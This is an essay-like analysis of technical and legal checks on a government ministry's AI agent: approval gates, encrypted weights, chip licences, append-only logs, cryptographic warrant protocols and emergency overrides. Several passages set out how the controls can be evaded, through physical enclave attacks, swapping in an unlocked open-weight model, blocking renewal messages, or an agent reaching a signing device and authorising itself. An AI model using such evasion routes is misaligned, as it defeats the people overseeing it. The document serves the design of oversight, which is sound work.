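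The most serious problem is that the government controls the building where the machines are kept, which gives it physical access to them. Researchers with physical access have defeated the current enclave protections of both Intel and AMD. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) that it plans no fix, because the product is not meant to resist physical attacks. Intel (2025) also says the research does not change its position that such attacks are out of scope.

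This position is reasonable for companies whose customers mainly fear hackers and other tenants of the same data centre. It is much less reassuring when the possible attacker owns the building and employs the guards. An enclave in the ministry's basement would stop an ordinary administrator but perhaps not a determined intelligence service. Parliament could require the servers to be kept in a data centre run by the custodian or a court, where the ministry's staff could enter only under supervision. Most of the protection would then come from someone else controlling the machines.

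### Chips that stop without a licence

Some researchers want to build the lock into the AI chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains one such design, offline licensing, in which a licence is a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computing. When the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or slows until its operator gets another licence. Ansari describes a version in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Intel already sells a product that unlocks features of its processors in a similar way.

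Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can therefore block a signal to stop. A licence that expires avoids this problem because the chip stops unless the licence is renewed.

*Resourced Authority* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. Its licence specifies a model, a period and a budget, and the chip enforces the budget without contacting anyone. The budget must be in units the hardware can count, such as operations, running time or tool calls. Whoever holds the key that signs the licences has the real authority, so the design allows several representatives or institutions to share it.

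For example, the commissioners' office might sign a licence each Monday, valid for seven days and 2,000 tool calls, if the servers had attested to a working gate. If the ministry removed the gate on Tuesday, its chips would stop by the following Monday at the latest. The chip could count the calls but could not determine whether a freeze was justified, so the licence could only supplement the commissioners' signatures.

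Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors all data entering and leaving the chip. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret keys and could also destroy the chip. The second processor could enforce a set of rules, and changing them could require signatures from several parties. The proposal is mainly about agreements between states, where a majority of governments might have to sign.

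One feature relevant to the ownership objection is that an owner could commit its devices to certain rules for a fixed period, during which not even the owner could revoke the commitment. A newly elected government could bind its chips to the approval requirement for five years, for example. It could renew the commitment some months before it expired, so that a failure to renew would give everyone else advance warning. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that some basic uses should always remain possible, as a kind of bill of rights for owners against whoever issues the licences. A ministry could then keep writing letters to taxpayers during a dispute with the commissioners.

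*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a rival design that spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which can halt a necessary part of it. Ansari reports that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Even 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million transistors, which is less than half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

Nobody can buy such a chip yet. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs conceptual and recommends pursuing offline licensing in parallel. Ansari's review, which covers work up to 2026, rates hardware off-switches and flexHEGs as plausible but lacking working prototypes, and multi-party signing for training runs as speculative. It cites an estimate that on-chip controls of this kind would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. If chip makers started now,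 the controls would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034.

American politics is also moving away from compulsory off-switches. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in March 2026, concerns verifying where exported chips are. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund defends the bill partly by quoting a clause that bars interpreting it as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Nvidia also opposes kill switches. The industry's association called even location checks potentially infeasible, but a congressman who supports the bill says Nvidia privately told him it could build them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In mid-November the bill was still only a candidate for inclusion in the annual defence act.

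### Code locks on nuclear weapons

States have put locks on equipment far more important to them than AI chips. A permissive action link keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The earliest links were simple combination locks that blocked a circuit or part of the mechanism. Later designers put the lock deep inside the weapon and encrypted some of the settings it needs to detonate properly. Someone who bypasses the lock still lacks those settings, much as a ministry that deletes the approval gate still can't read the model's weights. The nuclear physicist Peter Zimmerman quoted a weapons designer who thought bypassing a link should be extremely hard.

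The United States introduced the links because it worried that allied forces might take control of US weapons stationed in their countries, and that an American general could start a nuclear war alone. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered links for all US nuclear weapons in Europe. The armed forces resisted for years because they feared for their independence and thought a faulty lock might disable a warhead in a crisis. The navy was the last to fit them, in 1996 or 1997.

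A disputed story from those years shows how an operator can defeat a lock without breaking it. Bruce Blair, a nuclear safety expert, said Strategic Air Command set every launch code for its Minuteman missiles to 00000000 because it feared crews would not have the codes when they needed them. By his account, the launch checklist required crews to confirm the zeros until 1977. The Air Force told a House committee that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. Whether this contradicts Blair depends on what "enable" means, and the public evidence doesn't settle it.

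The ministry could also get around the lock by persuading three commissioners to leave their signing devices and PINs with a duty clerk, so that urgent freezes would not have to wait. The ministry could then approve its own requests, while the gate would remain intact and the attestation reports would show nothing wrong. Surprise visits by an inspector would detect this better than any cryptographic check.

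The links also mean that a state can physically possess a weapon without controlling it. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory, but using the weapons depended on links and a command system that Russia controlled. Ukraine agreed to give the weapons up in 1994. This is the closest case to an outside key holder, though the key holder was a foreign power with its own interests. Pakistan feared that link technology from the United States would contain a hidden off-switch. Any government that buys foreign AI chips with a licence requirement could fear the same.

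The links have one major limitation as a precedent for the ministry's lock. In the United States, only the executive branch holds the codes, which help the president control generals. The links therefore show that a government can restrain its subordinates with a technical lock for decades, despite their objections, but not that it will restrain itself the same way. Britain long relied on procedure for its own weapons and trusted officers to follow orders, just as it trusts officials to wait for the commissioner under its double lock.

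### Replacing the locked model with an unlocked one

An AI model is easier to replace than a warhead, and a ministry can do it in days. It could download an open-weight model, whose weights are public, and run it on its own servers without a key from a custodian. It could also find chips without difficulty. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that data-centre chips already in circulation, some too old for attestation, will go on working outside any hardware controls for a long time. Picking out suspicious transfers doesn't require the best model, so a free one might work nearly as well.

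Encrypting the weights therefore prevents unapproved use of AI for a task only if no unlocked model can perform that task. This might be true of a few very advanced tasks, such as finding unknown flaws in foreign computer networks, until someone publishes a comparable model. Petrie and colleagues likewise expect flexHEGs to control only the most compute-intensive frontier of AI. For most tasks, parliament should instead lock something that the ministry can't download.

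| What is locked | What the ministry needs to get past it | Would an unlocked model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts, by a gate at the bank | The bank's cooperation | No, because the bank checks every command |
| Travel records, by encryption | The custodian's key, or a successful attack on the enclave | No, unless the ministry has kept a readable copy |
| Model weights, by encryption | The same | Yes, if it is good enough for the task |
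| Nothing except the ministry's own software | An engineer and an afternoon | Yes, but the ministry hardly needs one |

For some tasks, there is nothing to lock except the government's own machines. If the ministry already holds readable recordings of phone calls and wants a model to search them for critics of the government, any competent model will do. Parliament can forbid such searches on a system without a gate and send inspectors to look for ungated systems. The visits have to be unannounced, because people who know when auditors are coming can move the equipment first, as Rehman (2026) says of chip inspections in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Even then, a small model on a few old chips would be easy to hide among the ministry's ordinary servers.

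### What a removable lock can still do

A defender of the design can concede most of this and still argue that a lock is useful if removing it takes many people, takes time and leaves evidence. Ansari similarly argues that the right standard for AI hardware in general is that it shows signs of tampering, because tamper-proof hardware is not a realistic goal. The comparison is with international nuclear inspectors, who can't physically prevent a country from diverting uranium but make it likely that other countries will find out.

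The number of people needed to remove the lock matters because any of them might refuse or talk to a journalist. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is then 19 per cent if the job takes two people and 72 per cent if it takes twelve. But a ministry would choose its helpers carefully, and if the chance for each were 1 per cent, the figure for twelve people would fall to 11 per cent.

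Time helps only if someone uses it to respond. If the ministry's servers normally request the model's key from the custodian every Monday and one Monday they don't, the custodian can ask the ministry why and send an inspector the same day. The missing request is itself evidence, and a gate that works only after a public log has recorded the approval would provide more. A court could then order the ministry to stop, or the banks could refuse all its commands until the custodian had seen a working gate.

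This reply becomes weaker as AI improves. If the ministry's coding agents can write, install and test a replacement for the gate over a weekend, the job may need one official instead of twelve engineers. Software would then replace the engineers who might have refused, as it already replaced the clerks who used to freeze accounts.

The reply fails when the harm is done before anyone can respond. If the ministry disables the lock and freezes the opposition's accounts for the three days before an election, a court ruling the following week would come too late to help the opposition's campaign. The reply also fails when nobody with power acts on the evidence, for example because the system is secret and only the minister's allies see the custodian's warnings. If parliament openly repeals the requirement, the engineers who remove the lock are obeying the law and have no reason to refuse, so the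 lock has only forced the government to act in public.

The ministry would be least likely to be noticed if it left the lock in place and worked around it. It could keep the approved agent running, send the commissioners a steady supply of reasonable requests, and do its improper searches with a downloaded model on another server. The custodian would get its request every Monday, every hash would match, and the commissioners would see nothing unusual. Encrypting the records themselves would prevent this, but only if the ministry had not already copied them.

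## Expiry, withdrawal and a record that cannot be quietly changed

Even if the ministry never tampers with the gate, an approval can outlast the reasons for it. The approval for Novak's account runs until 6 January. Suppose the commissioners learn on 12 December that the suspicious transfers came from the sale of a flat, and they want to end the freeze 25 days early. Novak's lawyer wants a record that shows who approved what and when, and that neither the ministry nor the commissioners can rewrite.

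### Three ways to end an approval

The simplest method is a fixed expiry date. The gate compares the date in the approval with its own clock, so it needs no messages that the ministry could block to prolong the freeze. But Novak would have to wait the full 25 days. The method also requires the gate's clock to be right. The ministry can't change the bank's clock, but it could set back the clock of a gate in its own building. Such a gate should request the time from the commissioners' office and send a random number with the request. The office must include that number in its signed answer, so that the ministry can't replay an earlier answer.

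The commissioners' office can end an approval early by adding it to a signed withdrawal list, and the gate fetches the latest version every minute. Withdrawals therefore take effect quickly unless the connection fails. If the gate then keeps using the last list it received, the ministry can stop a withdrawal from taking effect by blocking the updated list, which is easy when the messages cross the ministry's network. If the gate instead suspends every approval whenever the connection fails, a broken cable will unfreeze every suspect's account at that bank.

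The office can also require approvals to be renewed at short intervals. The commissioners' original approval still sets the final date, but the gate keeps the account frozen only while it holds a recent renewal. To withdraw the approval, the office stops renewing it. As with chip licences that expire, the ministry gains nothing by blocking the office's messages, because that would also stop the renewals. But a long network failure also lifts every freeze, and a real criminal could empty an account before the connection returned.

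| Method | If the network fails | If the operator blocks messages | Longest delay after a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | Nothing changes | Nothing changes | Up to 30 days |
| List, and the gate keeps using an old one | New withdrawals don't arrive | The withdrawal has no effect | A minute normally, up to 30 days if blocked |
| List, and the gate suspends approvals without a new one | Every approval stops | Every approval stops | About a minute |
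| Short approvals with renewal | Approvals stop when they run out | Approvals stop when they run out | One renewal period |

### From 24 hours to 35 seconds

With renewals, the delay before a withdrawal takes effect is longest just after the office has renewed an approval. If the office renews an approval at 09:00 on Monday and a commissioner withdraws it a second later, a 24-hour approval lasts until 09:00 on Tuesday and a 10-minute approval until 09:10 on Monday. If withdrawals come at random times, the average delay is half as long. Renewing early makes the longest delay longer. If the office sends each 10-minute renewal two minutes before the previous one ends, the longest delay is 12 minutes.

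The computer also needs time to stop what it is doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a system that halts the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order. Adding this to the basic worst cases gives a delay of 24 hours and 35 seconds with a 24-hour approval, or 10 minutes and 35 seconds with a 10-minute one. Stopping the computer accounts for 0.04 per cent of the first delay and about 6 per cent of the second, so the length of the approval, which parliament can choose, matters far more. OpenAI was halting its own jobs by choice, so its figure shows how fast the technology can work but doesn't establish how quickly an unwilling ministry would act.

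Approvals that expire quickly require a lot of signing. A 30-day freeze needs 30 daily renewals, or 4,320 at ten-minute intervals. If the ministry made 1,000 such freezes a year, about 82 would be in force at any time, and the office would have to sign about 11,800 ten-minute renewals a day, which only a server could do. The server's key should work only for extending approvals that the commissioners have already signed, and never past the final date. Someone who stole the key could then keep a withdrawn freeze in force but could not start a new one.

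Daily renewals and a withdrawal list work well together for freezes. If the office has a direct line to the bank, a withdrawal takes effect within about a minute. If the line fails, the gate keeps using its old list, and a withdrawn freeze ends within a day. Engineers also have up to a day to repair the line before genuine freezes lapse. Ten-minute approvals are better when the agent is watching travel records for a suspect's next journey, because an outage only delays the alert. No method can undo a finished search, since the officials already know the answer.

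### A log built from hashes

An ordinary database would be a poor record of all this, because its administrator can edit it. The commissioners' office might add an approval after Novak complains, or delete one that has become embarrassing. An append-only log lets people add entries but makes any change to the old ones detectable.

Suppose the log has eight entries. The software hashes each entry, then combines the eight hashes in pairs and hashes each pair to get four more. It repeats this to get two hashes, then one, called the root hash, which is unrelated to the root key. Changing a single digit in any entry changes the root hash. The office signs the root hash together with the number of entries.

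If the approval for Novak's account is entry 3, the office can prove that the log includes it by giving his lawyer three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The lawyer then makes the following check:

1. Hash entry 3.
2. Combine the result with the hash of entry 4, and hash the pair.
3. Combine that result with the hash for entries 1 and 2, and hash again.
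4. Combine that result with the hash for entries 5 to 8, and hash once more.
5. Compare the final result with the signed root hash.

Each time the log doubles in size, the proof needs one more hash. For a log with a million entries, it needs 20, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. With SHA-256, those hashes take up 640 bytes, whereas a list of all the entries' hashes would take up 32 megabytes.

To add entry 9, the software hashes it, then hashes the result together with the old root hash to get a new root hash. Anyone who kept the old root hash can repeat this calculation to confirm that the first eight entries have not changed. Later additions require a few more hashes, but the check works the same way.

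The log should also contain requests, refusals and withdrawals. If it listed only approvals, the ministry could keep asking commissioners until it found willing ones, and the refusals would go unrecorded. Anyone who later reviews an emergency override will need the same record.

### Outside witnesses

Even if a log passes all these checks, its operator can deceive people by keeping two versions. The commissioners' office could show the bank a version with an approval for Novak's account and show inspectors another without it. *New Applications of Public Ledgers* (Kaptchuk, 2020) describes a log Google ran of the certificates that identify websites. Its security depended on Google keeping the signing key private, and the public relied on Google to publish updates regularly.

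Outside witnesses reduce this dependence. A university, a court, the bar association, a newspaper and a foreign regulator could each receive the signed root hash every ten minutes, along with the hashes needed to check that the new version extends the last one. Each would add its own signature only if the check succeeded. If two witnesses compared records and found that the office had signed different root hashes for the same number of entries, they would have evidence of fraud that anyone could verify.

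The gate could accept an approval only if it is in the log and three of the five witnesses have signed the root hash. Inspectors would also require three signatures. Any two groups of three witnesses share at least one member, so the office could not get two versions of the log accepted unless some witness signed both. The witnesses can't tell whether an entry is true or whether the commissioners had good reasons for it.

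### Orders the public may not read

A public log would defeat its purpose if a suspect could read about a freeze before it happened. A search of travel records may have to stay secret for years. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) argues that governments can publish their procedures in full while keeping the content of a particular investigation secret. Cryptography can also be used to check individual secret orders.

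The basic tool is a commitment, a value that fixes a document without revealing it. The office adds a random 256-bit string to the approval, hashes the two together and publishes only the hash. If it later reveals the approval and the string, anyone can check that they produce the published hash. The office can't substitute another approval, because it would have to find one with the same hash. Without the random string, someone who knew the standard form could hash an approval for every account at the bank and see which one matched. The sealed orders in the 2014 warrant protocol also relied on commitments.

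Frankle and colleagues designed their 2018 system for American courts, where judges temporarily seal orders for electronic surveillance. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, found that courts forget many of these orders, so they stay secret permanently. He proposed a public cover sheet for each sealed order. In Frankle and colleagues' cryptographic version, the judge posts a commitment to the order and, at a minimum, the seal's expiry date. The public can count the orders immediately and demand to see each one once its seal expires.

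If the commissioners adopted this, everyone could see when the office missed a date. The law could require the office either to open the commitment on that date or to post a signed extension with a new date. A judge might still worry that the entry itself would warn a suspect, for instance in a district with little crime. Frankle and colleagues suggest that a higher court could post entries on behalf of its judges, or that judges could sign as anonymous members of a group.

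Counting orders doesn't show whether investigators obeyed them, so the system also uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agency posts a cryptographic commitment to the email address in its request to a company, along with a proof that the address is the one in the judge's order. Anyone can check the proof without learning the address. If linking the request to a particular order would reveal too much, the agency can prove that the address matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders without saying which.

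Courts may also want to publish totals without showing one another their figures. Suppose two judges have issued 7 and 5 orders, there are three servers, and all sums are reduced to their remainders after division by 100. One judge splits 7 into 40, 81 and 86, which add up to 207 and leave 7. The other splits 5 into 12, 64 and 29. Each judge sends one number to each server. The servers' sums are 52, 45 and 15, which add up to 112 and leave 12, the correct total. No single server can work out either judge's figure. Frankle and colleagues used twelve servers for this, one for each regional federal appeals court.

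| Task | Measured result |
|---|---|
| Size of a proof | 287 bytes |
| Creating a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking that a request matches a particular order | A few milliseconds |
| Checking that it matches one of 1,000 orders | 338 milliseconds |
| Adding up figures from 1,000 judges | Less than 20 seconds |
| Counting how many judges exceeded a limit | Tens of minutes in the larger tests |

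The researchers ran these tests on a single computer with 16 processor cores and used random figures for the totals. The courts' real networks would be slower, but the reports come out only once or twice a year, so there would be plenty of time. MIT CSAIL (2018), the researchers' laboratory, quotes Judge Smith, who called the system a proof of concept and said he hoped court administrators would embrace it.

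The design has two weak points when applied to the ministry's agent. First, someone has to generate public keys from random numbers before anyone can create proofs, and a person who kept those numbers could later prove false statements. Frankle and colleagues would have several institutions generate the keys together, which is safe if at least one of them is honest, so the ministry must not do it alone. Second, the system assumes that courts post every order, as the rules require. A gate that accepts only logged approvals removes much of the need for this assumption, because it would reject any order that a commissioner signed but did not post.

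### A go-between that checks the data

In *SAMPL* (2019), Panwar, Vishwanathan and colleagues doubt that companies would report an agency that broke the rules. They cite a US Justice Department finding that company employees gave phone records to the FBI after spoken or emailed requests, without legal process. They also object that Frankle and colleagues' proofs show that investigators know what an order says, not that they comply with it. This is somewhat unfair, since the proofs can also show that a request names the right account. But the ones Frankle and colleagues built don't examine the data the company hands over.

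SAMPL adds an independent watchdog, called the Enforcer, between the agency and the company. Every request and reply goes through the Enforcer, which checks that the request stays within the judge's order and that the reply contains only emails from the right person and period. It knows the person only by a pseudonym and can't read the emails.

Hash trees make this possible. The company groups each user's encrypted emails into batches of, for example, 64, and the user signs the root hash of each batch. When the company later hands over an email, it includes the six hashes needed to recompute the root hash. The Enforcer can then verify that the email belongs to the user named in the order and check its date, which is not encrypted. If the reply passes these checks, the agency receives the encrypted emails, and the company sends it the decryption key directly.

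Panwar and colleagues tested SAMPL on four desktop computers. Each user's zero-knowledge proof took about one millisecond to create and another to check. Total checking time grew in proportion to the number of users, up to the 30 they tested, so speed should not be an obstacle.

SAMPL assumes that the Enforcer is honest and that the agency and company never communicate without its knowledge. The second assumption is harder to guarantee, and Panwar and colleagues accept that they can't easily prevent a private exchange when both sides want it. A similar go-between could still help with the ministry's travel records. The custodian could check that each answer contained only the journeys the commissioners had approved, and the ministry's clerks would never receive the rest.

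### Warrants that work only once published

In these systems, investigators who ignore the log can still get the data if the company cooperates. In *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (2021), Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer asked whether a system could make access technically impossible without publication. They studied encrypted messages, which normally only the sender and recipient can read.

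After a judge approves a warrant, the police must activate it by publishing a proof that it obeys a public policy, such as a limit on the number of people under surveillance, and any information about the warrant that the law requires them to disclose. Only then can they read the messages that the warrant covers. Someone who steals the police's keys also has to publish before using them, so the public or an auditor can discover the theft and replace the keys. Green and colleagues call this abuse-resistant and stress that abuse remains possible.

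In the prospective version, the police can read only messages sent after they activate the warrant. Each sender's app fetches the latest police entry from the public log and encrypts two copies of the message, one for the recipient and one that the police can open only if an active warrant covers the message. Without such a warrant, the police can learn nothing about the contents from their copy. The police therefore never hold a key that opens everyone's messages.

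The retrospective version would also let the police read messages sent before anyone suspected the sender. This is much harder, because the sender has to lock a message so that a warrant that doesn't exist yet can open it. The traditional solution is a master key, but a thief could use one without leaving a trace. Green and colleagues replace it with extractable witness encryption, in which a proof of a given statement unlocks the message. Here the statement would be that the police had published a valid warrant. Cryptographers think a general version of this tool is unlikely to exist. Green and colleagues proved that any retrospective system meeting their definition would yield a form of the tool, so a cleverer design can't avoid the problem. They conclude that retrospective surveillance may be inherently prone to abuse.

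They do not propose using either version in practice, and note that determined criminals could encrypt their messages separately. But the distinction is useful for the ministry's law. A gate can easily make a freeze or an alert about a suspect's next journey depend on a published approval, because both apply to future events. Last year's travel records already exist, and cryptography alone offers no practical way to keep them locked until a search is approved. Someone has to hold a key to them, so parliament must trust either a custodian or a piece of hardware.

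### A program that runs only after a log entry

*Giving State to the Stateless* (Kaptchuk, Green and Miers, 2019) shows how the hardware could work. The design combines an enclave, the sealed part of a processor, with a public log. The enclave runs its program only after it receives proof that a particular entry is in the log. One application the paper lists is a file that nobody can open without leaving a record.

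Suppose the enclave holds the key to the travel records. A search would go like this:

1. The ministry publishes a commitment to the search, marked with the enclave's identifier.
2. The log returns a copy of its entries and a signed proof of publication.
3. The ministry gives these to the enclave, together with the search, the commissioners' approval and the enclave's encrypted notes from its last run.
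4. The enclave checks the approval, the proof, and that the search matches the latest commitment marked with its identifier. It also checks that the number of such entries agrees with the counter in its notes.
5. It runs the search, increases the counter, and returns the answer and the new encrypted notes.

The enclave needs the counter because it may have no permanent memory. The ministry stores the enclave's notes and carries all its messages, so it could restore last week's notes and present last week's log. But that log contains a commitment to last week's search, so the enclave would only repeat that search. Kaptchuk and colleagues also make the enclave derive any random numbers from its inputs, so a repeated search gives the same answer and the ministry learns nothing new.

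To run a new search, the ministry has to publish a new entry and obtain a newer copy of the log. That copy contains any withdrawal the commissioners have posted in the meantime, so the ministry can't hide the withdrawal by blocking messages. If the ministry published an entry on Monday and the commissioners posted a withdrawal on Tuesday, it could still run the search on Wednesday, but Monday's entry would remain in the log for inspectors to question.

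The log entry has to come before the search, because an enclave can't force the ministry to publish anything afterwards. It can only stop running, which is no penalty if the ministry already has the answer it wanted.

The method also depends on the security of the log and the enclave, and someone with physical access to the enclave may be able to break it. On some public blockchains, proof of publication can be forged, but doing so is expensive. A government might consider the expense worthwhile, so a log with independent witnesses looks safer for this purpose.

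### Actions that never reach the gate

A log can be complete, consistent and properly witnessed while the ministry does something else. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't ensure that a log matches real events. If an agency and a company collude, they can post nothing, or post a false but consistent story. The researchers leave this case to the courts, where a judge who receives the data as evidence should check that the log accounts for it. This check would be a stronger deterrent to a prosecutor who needs a conviction than to an intelligence service that never intends to go to trial.

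Comparing the log with other records can reveal some missing entries. If the bank has 83 accounts frozen at the ministry's request and the log shows 82 approvals in force, somebody has bypassed the gate. Novak can also ask the bank for the entry that approved his freeze and check that it is in the log, using about 20 hashes. If the law made every unlogged freeze void, the bank would have good reason to keep the proof ready. If a branch manager informally agreed to block a card after a call from the ministry and cited "technical reasons", the block would not appear in either record, but the customer would notice it.

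Secret searches are harder to detect because the people in the records don't know they have anything to complain about. If the ministry has kept a readable copy of the travel records, searching it adds nothing to the log, and every witness can honestly sign the log. Detection would then depend on an inspector finding the copy or an official admitting that it exists.

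## Emergencies in which no judge can be reached

A ministry has its strongest excuse for bypassing the approval requirement in an emergency, for example when money is leaving an account at two in the morning and no commissioner can be reached. If the law gives officials no way to act, they will probably find their own, such as asking a friendly branch manager for help or borrowing a signing device. The law can instead provide an emergency override, which allows a designated task to run before the commissioners have signed.

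### Acting first and asking later

British and American surveillance laws already include emergency procedures. Britain's is in section 24 of the Investigatory Powers Act, *Approval of warrants issued in urgent cases*. The United States has one for foreign intelligence, in the U.S. Code section *Issuance of order*, and another for criminal investigations, in the section *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*.

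| | British urgent warrant | US foreign intelligence | US criminal wiretap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start | Whoever can issue the warrant, normally a minister | The Attorney General | An officer designated by a senior Justice Department official or a state's chief prosecutor |
| Grounds | An urgent need | An emergency, and facts that would justify a court order | Danger of death or serious injury, a threat to national security, or organised crime, and grounds for a court order |
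| Deadline | A commissioner decides by the end of the third working day | The government applies to a judge within 7 days | The officer applies to a judge within 48 hours |
| If the judge refuses | The warrant lapses, and the commissioner may order the material destroyed | No court or agency may receive it as evidence, and officials may not otherwise use what it reveals about Americans, with narrow exceptions | The law treats the recordings as illegally obtained, and the person named receives notice |

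The British deadline is for the commissioner's decision, while the two American deadlines are only for the officials' application. In a criminal case, an interception that starts on Saturday can therefore continue after the officer applies on Monday, until the judge refuses or the officer has heard what he or she was listening for. Foreign intelligence surveillance must stop after seven days if no judge has approved it. The Attorney General must also tell a judge when authorising it, so the court knows about the emergency before it sees any evidence.

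The British period counts only working days, so it can last longer than three calendar days. For a warrant issued on Christmas Eve 2026, the third working day is 31 December, a week later.

A minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to overrule a commissioner's refusal of an ordinary warrant, but not of an urgent one. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, however, everything officials did before the urgent warrant lapsed stays lawful, as does anything they could not stop in time. If the ministry's law copied this rule, Novak could not claim that an emergency freeze had been unlawful while it lasted, even if the commissioners later rejected it.

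According to IPCO, 264 of Britain's 3,058 interception warrants in 2024 (8.6 per cent) were urgent. So were 565 of the 3,028 warrants (18.7 per cent) for equipment interference, the legal term for hacking. Commissioners refused only nine warrants of these two kinds that year, so nearly all the urgent ones must have been approved on review.

American figures are less informative. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reports 254 final applications for foreign intelligence surveillance and searches in 2025 but does not separately count emergencies, which the government reports to congressional committees under the U.S. Code. The summary of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* gives a total of 1,735 authorised wiretaps, also without a count of emergencies.

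According to the department's letter, the foreign intelligence court received 257 proposed applications in 2025. It modified 82 of the proposed orders, partly denied 15 and rejected three applications completely, so review changed the outcome in nearly two cases out of five. In an emergency, officials act before a judge can make such changes.

### Should the gate refuse or allow?

When no signature arrives, the gate must still either allow or refuse the action. Suppose the agent detects a series of suspicious transfers taking €50,000 out of an account at 02:00 and requests a freeze. If the gate refuses and the suspicion is right, the money will be abroad by morning. But a freeze based on a wrong suspicion leaves an innocent person unable to pay for a hotel room or a prescription until somebody reviews the case.

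A simple calculation seems to favour allowing the freeze. Let *p* be the chance that the suspicion is right, *L* the loss if a justified freeze comes too late, and *W* the harm of a mistaken freeze. Allowing the freeze does less harm on average when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*. If *L* is €50,000 and *W* is €2,000 in missed payments, fees and distress, this holds when *p* is above about 4 per cent. On these figures, the gate should allow almost any freeze that a competent official requests.

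But the calculation treats *p* as fixed, although the ministry can change it by choosing which requests reach the gate without a signature. If the gate allows unsigned freezes whenever the commissioners don't respond, the ministry has an incentive to save its weakest cases for three in the morning or to cut the line to the commissioners' office. *W* may also be far more than €2,000 if the account belongs to a political party the week before an election.

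If the gate refuses by default, the ministry has a reason to pay for night staff at the commissioners' office, because it cannot carry out a freeze when its call goes unanswered. The gate should therefore refuse unless someone deliberately invokes an override, puts their name to it and has to justify it afterwards.

Some tasks must be done faster than even a commissioner who is awake can approve them. Suppose the ministry has a second agent that protects the computers controlling the electricity grid, and this agent can cut a company's machines off from the network. If malicious software doubles the number of infected machines every 30 seconds, one infected machine becomes 1,024 in five minutes, about the time a commissioner needs to read a short file. Refusing to let the agent act without approval could cause a blackout, but allowing it could let the agent disconnect a hospital because of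 a false alarm, or a newspaper because the ministry wanted it silenced.

*18 USC 3125* already lets American investigators trace connections for up to 48 hours without court approval in certain emergencies, including an ongoing criminal attack on a protected computer. Disconnecting a company is much more drastic than tracing an attack, so somebody independent has to decide before the attack begins which machines the grid agent may disconnect and when.

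### Five ways to build an override

The law could combine several overrides. The time limits below are examples that parliament could change.

| Override | Who triggers it | Limits | What it records | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty rota | The ministry asks, and the commissioners on call sign | The same as for an ordinary approval | The time of each call and answer | The ministry saves weak requests for a lenient or exhausted commissioner |
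| Lower threshold | One commissioner on duty | 24 hours, and only other commissioners can extend it | Who signed, and whom the office failed to reach | One compliant commissioner or one stolen key is enough |
| Self-authorisation | A named senior official at the ministry | 12 hours, once per account, within a monthly quota | The official's name, the reasons and a hash of the evidence | The ministry acts on a weak case when 12 hours is all it needs |
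| Sealed keys | A third body, such as the registry of the highest court | Only after the commissioners' office has been silent for a day, and for a few approvals | The broken seal and a public notice | A government disables the office to bring the keys into use |
| Advance approval | The agent, when conditions set by the commissioners are met | A fixed trigger, duration and number of uses | Every use, and the readings that triggered it | The ministry obtains broad terms or fakes the trigger |

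The duty rota is the least risky because judges still decide first, but it requires many commissioners. If three must be on call every night, each member of a panel of five would be on call for 219 nights a year. With 13 commissioners, as at IPCO, each would be on call for 84 nights, on top of the 80 days a year that IPCO's commissioners already work. A small panel will therefore want to let one person sign at night.

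Lowering the threshold is easy if the commissioners have separate keys, because the gate can simply require one signature instead of three. With a shared key, the threshold is built into the key itself, so the commissioners would need a second key for emergencies. In either case, the ministry must not choose which commissioner to ask. The commissioners' office could send the banks a signed message each evening naming the duty commissioner, and the gate would accept a lone signature only from that person. A thief would then need the key of whoever was on duty that night.

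Letting the ministry authorise itself is closest to the surveillance statutes. The official's signing device must be beyond the agent's reach, or the agent could authorise itself. The gate improves on the statutes because it can end the action without the ministry's help. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires the person carrying out an urgent warrant for bulk hacking to stop as soon as is reasonably practicable if a commissioner refuses it, whereas the gate at the bank unfreezes the account itself.

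For emergency wiretaps, the D.C. Code, the local law of Washington, requires investigators to begin their application within 12 hours and complete it within 72. They must therefore commit to an explanation while events are fresh, but they have time to assemble the full file. A similar rule could require the ministry to give brief reasons when it freezes the account and send the evidence a few hours later.

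Sealed keys are for when the commissioners' office itself is lost, for example in a flood or a cyberattack. The office could send each bank a signed message every hour over a line the ministry does not control, so that the gate does not rely on the ministry to report the loss. The gate would accept the sealed keys only after 24 hours without a message. The keys should stop working after a week. They should also be awkward to reach, since convenience was the alleged reason for setting missile launch codes to eight zeros.

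Advance approval is the only one of the five that suits the grid agent. The commissioners might sign these terms once a month:

- The agent may act only when two sensors that the ministry does not run report the same attack.
- It may disconnect up to 20 machines at a time, for up to 30 minutes.
- It may do this three times before the approval expires.
- It may never disconnect hospitals, emergency services or news organisations.

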